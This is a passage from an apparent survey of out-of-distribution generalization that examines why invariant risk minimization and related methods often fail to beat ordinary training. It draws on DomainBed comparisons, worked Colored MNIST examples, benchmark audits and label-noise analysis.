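Photographs may have thousands of spurious dimensions, while PACS has only four styles. Colored MNIST, where IRM did well, is unusually easy because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature.

For nonlinear networks, even many training environments may not be enough for IRM to isolate the core features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on inputs near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained (ERM) predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, the region near the training environments can contain all but one in a trillion training examples, so IRM's penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, this predictor matches ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong at least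 about 97% of the time. The result extends to V-REx and similar methods.

This proof shows that the training objective allows such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find one. IRM's success on Colored MNIST suggests that gradient descent sometimes finds something better. But if it did find such a predictor, an engineer could not detect the problem from the training environments, where the predictor looks invariant.

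### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can fail even with plenty of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. The loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the label.

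By symmetry, a predictor here needs only two numbers. Let it output a in the direction of the shape when shape and colour agree, and b in the direction of the shape when they conflict. If colour is right with frequency p, the practical penalty is zero when

(0.1 + 0.8p)a² + (0.9 − 0.8p)b² = (p − 0.1)a + (0.9 − p)b.

Both sides of the equation are linear in p, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of p satisfies it at every value. One solution, a = b = 0.8, uses only shape. Another, a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, depends on colour. The second solution has the lower training loss, and the practical version of IRM selects it.

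| Predictor | a | b | Loss, colour right 80% | Loss, colour right 75% | Loss, colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty doesn't detect the problem because it only tests whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would help. In the test environment, the average label is 0 when shape and colour agree, so an output of 0.96 is far too confident. When they conflict, the label matches the shape almost every time, so an output of 0.29 is not nearly confident enough. These two errors cancel out in the penalty. Adding more training environments does not help if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in all of them.

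The failure affects the predictors' confidence rather than their accuracy, since the first three all follow shape when it conflicts with colour and are 90% accurate everywhere. The failure was also milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. With the original proportions, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, IRM was clearly better.

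They also prove a more encouraging result: under the original constraint, two environments are almost always enough to find every invariant predictor if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the environments vary smoothly enough. This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a spurious grouping is unlikely to match in two environments by accident, whereas continuous features such as tint and watermark can be blended in infinitely many proportions until a blend matches.

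The encouraging result also assumes that the engineer knows the exact probabilities. In another example, Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. When the practical constraint was enforced exactly, the only predictor that satisfied it was the one that always answers 0. Penalizing violations instead of forbidding them avoids this, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

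### Repairs to invariant training

Later methods fix particular faults in earlier ones. V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments, so it goes wrong when one environment has more difficult cases. Wong and colleagues' weighted risk invariance corrects for this by comparing losses on a matched mix of cases.

Suppose 20% of patients smoke at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, and the right predictor has a loss of 0.3 for smokers and 0.1 for everyone else. Its average loss is 0.14 at A and 0.22 at B, so V-REx penalises it. Now weight each patient at A by how common that kind of patient is at B, and the other way round. The weighted loss at A is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.068, and the sum for B has the same terms. The penalty for the right predictor is therefore zero. In general, the method minimises

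Σ_e R^e(f) + λ Σ_{i≠j} (R^{i,j}(f) − R^{j,i}(f))²,

where R^{i,j}(f) is the average loss in environment i after weighting each example by the density of its core features in environment j.

The weights depend on the core features, which the method is meant to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the densities and training the predictor, but this process is not guaranteed to converge. Their proof that the method rejects spurious features covers linear regression and again requires more environments than spurious dimensions.

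On a version of Colored MNIST where some digits have noisier labels and the mix of digits differs between environments, the method scored 74.7%, compared with 61.3% for IRM, 58.2% for V-REx and 51.1% for ERM. Wong and colleagues chose the settings for every method using labelled data from the test environment.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes another repair, which replaces IRM's condition with a related one. On one version of Colored MNIST, the new method had a test loss of 0.29, close to an ideal predictor's 0.24, while IRM's best was 0.47. When IRM's constraint was enforced in a different way, its loss was 0.69 in both training and testing. A classifier that always gives each class a 50% chance has the same loss, so IRM had removed the useful cue along with the spurious one.

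The type of training environments an engineer has may matter more than the number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment that added a training environment to Colored MNIST. When colour had its usual relationship to the label in the extra environment, the methods' worst-case accuracy stayed far below their typical accuracy. When that relationship was reversed, most of the gap closed. But an engineer who has the reversed environment has already observed the kind of shift that the method was supposed to prepare the model for.

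### The DomainBed comparison

Papers on invariant training used different networks, datasets and tuning, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. Its first release covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, PACS and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

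Someone then has to pick one of the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose. The first uses images set aside from the training environments. The second holds out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that work best on the held-out environments. The third uses labelled images from the test environment. They consider this third method invalid as a benchmark but useful for seeing what is possible. The table gives accuracy in the hidden environments.

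| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best algorithm, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out training environments | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. The paper's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. The paper attributes this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation.

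The augmentation complicates the comparison, because ERM's good results came partly from a person's guess that colour would be unreliable. Except on the digit datasets, training images had their colours randomly altered and 10% of them were turned grey. The paper itself describes augmentation as a form of feature removal.

The Colored MNIST columns show why the choice of settings is part of the problem. The 52% is an average over three hidden environments, where colour is right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. That is about what one would expect if ERM scored 10% when the reversed environment was hidden and 73% when it was in the training data, since colour is then nearly useless on average. Networks that follow colour do well on data from the training environments, so choosing settings with that data leads to an IRM network that follows colour too. With 20 looks at the test environment, IRM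 gained 18 points, because the test labels supplied information that the training environments lacked.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. Wong and colleagues defend using test data to choose them. They argue that choosing on training data assumes the new environment resembles the old ones, and invariant training is meant to avoid that assumption. They describe the problem fairly, but an engineer who has labelled data from the new environment can do much more with it than choose a penalty.

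Pretraining also raises doubts, because a "hidden" environment is not really new if similar pictures were in the pretraining data. DomainBed's larger networks start from pretrained weights, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not say whether this is allowed.

The overall result has changed little since. On five real datasets from DomainBed, using frozen features from ERM, Wong and colleagues reported averages of 62.5% for weighted risk invariance, 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. In late 2025, researchers were still citing several comparisons in which no specialised method consistently beat ERM. The best method also varies by benchmark. In one set of results, last-layer retraining came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, another dataset with varied surroundings.

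### Do the benchmarks penalise spurious cues?

Supporters of removal can reply that these benchmarks are the wrong test. On most of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If spurious cues did serious harm there, relying on them should raise accuracy before the shift and lower it afterwards. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions.

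In the earlier example of shape and colour, shape is right 75% of the time. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time in training and 80% after the shift. Relying more on colour then raises accuracy both before and after the shift, so a model that does this scores higher on the benchmark, even though colour has become less dependable.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). The researchers recommend benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt familiar correlations.

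This weakens the case against removal methods, because a test where using spurious cues improves the score cannot show whether a method ignores them. But selecting benchmarks where those cues do harm favors removal by design. Such benchmarks measure whether a method can ignore an unstable cue, but provide little information about how often engineers will meet a shift that makes this worthwhile. Many of the audited datasets came from real hospitals, cameras and websites, so the rarity of harmful shifts in them is also evidence about how common such shifts are in practice.

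#### Failures hidden by the average

Averages may exaggerate that rarity. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for parts of the test data where the usual pattern reverses. Their method, OODSelect, has four steps.

1. Train many varied models on the training environments, up to 4,200 for one dataset, and measure their accuracy on new data from the same environments.
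2. Record which examples from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of those examples on which the models' accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with their accuracy in the training environments.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was +0.86 across all images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The table lists the largest subsets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

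| Dataset | Size of subset | Share of the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 250 | 6% |

A search through so many examples might produce a reversal by chance, but the check on separate models makes this less likely, and the correlation stayed positive in random subsets. Labelling errors are a more serious alternative explanation, since a better model disagrees more often with a wrong label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, which suggests that difficulty and mislabelling do not fully explain the reversal. However, they did not identify the cue responsible in each subset.

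The result is also easy to overstate, because a negative correlation is a tendency across thousands of models, and the best model on average isn't necessarily the worst on the subset. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that such a model "could be the worst model" for 6–75% of the new data. And OODSelect needs labels from the new environment, so it can find such failures only after someone has collected data there.

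### Labels for the cue and assumptions about it

An engineer who has labels for a suspected cue can work with data from a single environment, for example by using the weighting method of Makar and colleagues. If the labels cover many candidate cues, such as earrings, hair colour and glasses, the engineer can also rule out those that do not predict the class.

But the labels do not show which of the remaining candidates are spurious. Someone could annotate the bill in every bird photograph as easily as the background, and both would predict the class. Deciding which is spurious depends on a causal assumption, such as Makar and colleagues' premise that the class label and the cue are correlated but neither causes the other.

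Some methods replace the labels with an assumption about spurious cues, commonly that they are easy to learn. Li and colleagues point out in *Let Samples Speak* that this assumption fails on Colored MNIST if the task changes from naming digits to naming colours. Their method instead assumes that a harmful cue is stronger than the core feature. If the cue agrees with the label a fraction ρ of the time and is B times as large as the core feature, their proof requires (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. At 75% agreement, the cue must be more than about 1.41 times as large.

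When the cue is too weak to split a class into common and rare examples, the method leaves that class out of its correction. This is a sensible precaution, but a class can also split for legitimate reasons, as waterbirds do into gulls and pelicans. A method that treats every strong division as spurious could remove useful features.

#### Label noise

Label errors can make a network prefer the wrong cue, so engineers can check for them before they know which cues are unstable. In Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels and then chose colours to match the resulting labels, so colour also predicts the errors.

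If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the best weight on shape is the log-odds that shape agrees with the recorded label, ln((1 − η)/η). This weight is 1.10 when 25% of the labels are wrong and 2.94 when 5% are. A colour that agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 in both cases. When shape and colour disagree, the ERM prediction therefore matches colour if more than 10% of the labels are wrong and shape if fewer are.

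Label errors can lead a network to rely on a cue if the cue follows the recorded label rather than the truth. Suppose a hospital's software stamps a mark on scans according to the diagnosis in the file. The mark then repeats any mistake in the file, so a network can lower its loss by using it. If the mark instead followed the patient's true condition, it would not help a network that could already identify the condition perfectly without it, however many labels were wrong. Correcting the labels would make the first kind of mark less useful for lowering the loss, even if nobody had noticed it.

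Clean labels are not a complete solution, because a classifier can still learn to use a spurious cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent use the cue even on tasks so easy that one would expect them to succeed without it. The paper traces this to two kinds of imbalance, one geometric and one statistical, that the correlation between the cue and the label creates in the training data.

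### Which information has been enough?

Labelled data from the new environment have worked best, both for fitting a new last layer on Camelyon17 and for choosing IRM's settings on Colored MNIST. Unlabelled data are easier to get, but stable feature boosting can use them only if it starts with a predictor that already ignores the unstable cue.

If no such data exist, naming the cue correctly has been enough in several experiments, such as those on backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in SHIFT. But these cues were easy to guess, and correcting for one cue can make a network rely more on another that nobody has named.

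Data from several environments, with no other information, has been enough to identify the right cues in proofs and in small artificial datasets. But the proofs assume conditions that photographs are unlikely to meet, and the settings for the artificial datasets were usually chosen on test data. On real images, using several environments has not consistently beaten ERM. For one of their own benchmarks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that someone who wants to classify cartoons should simply collect and label a few.
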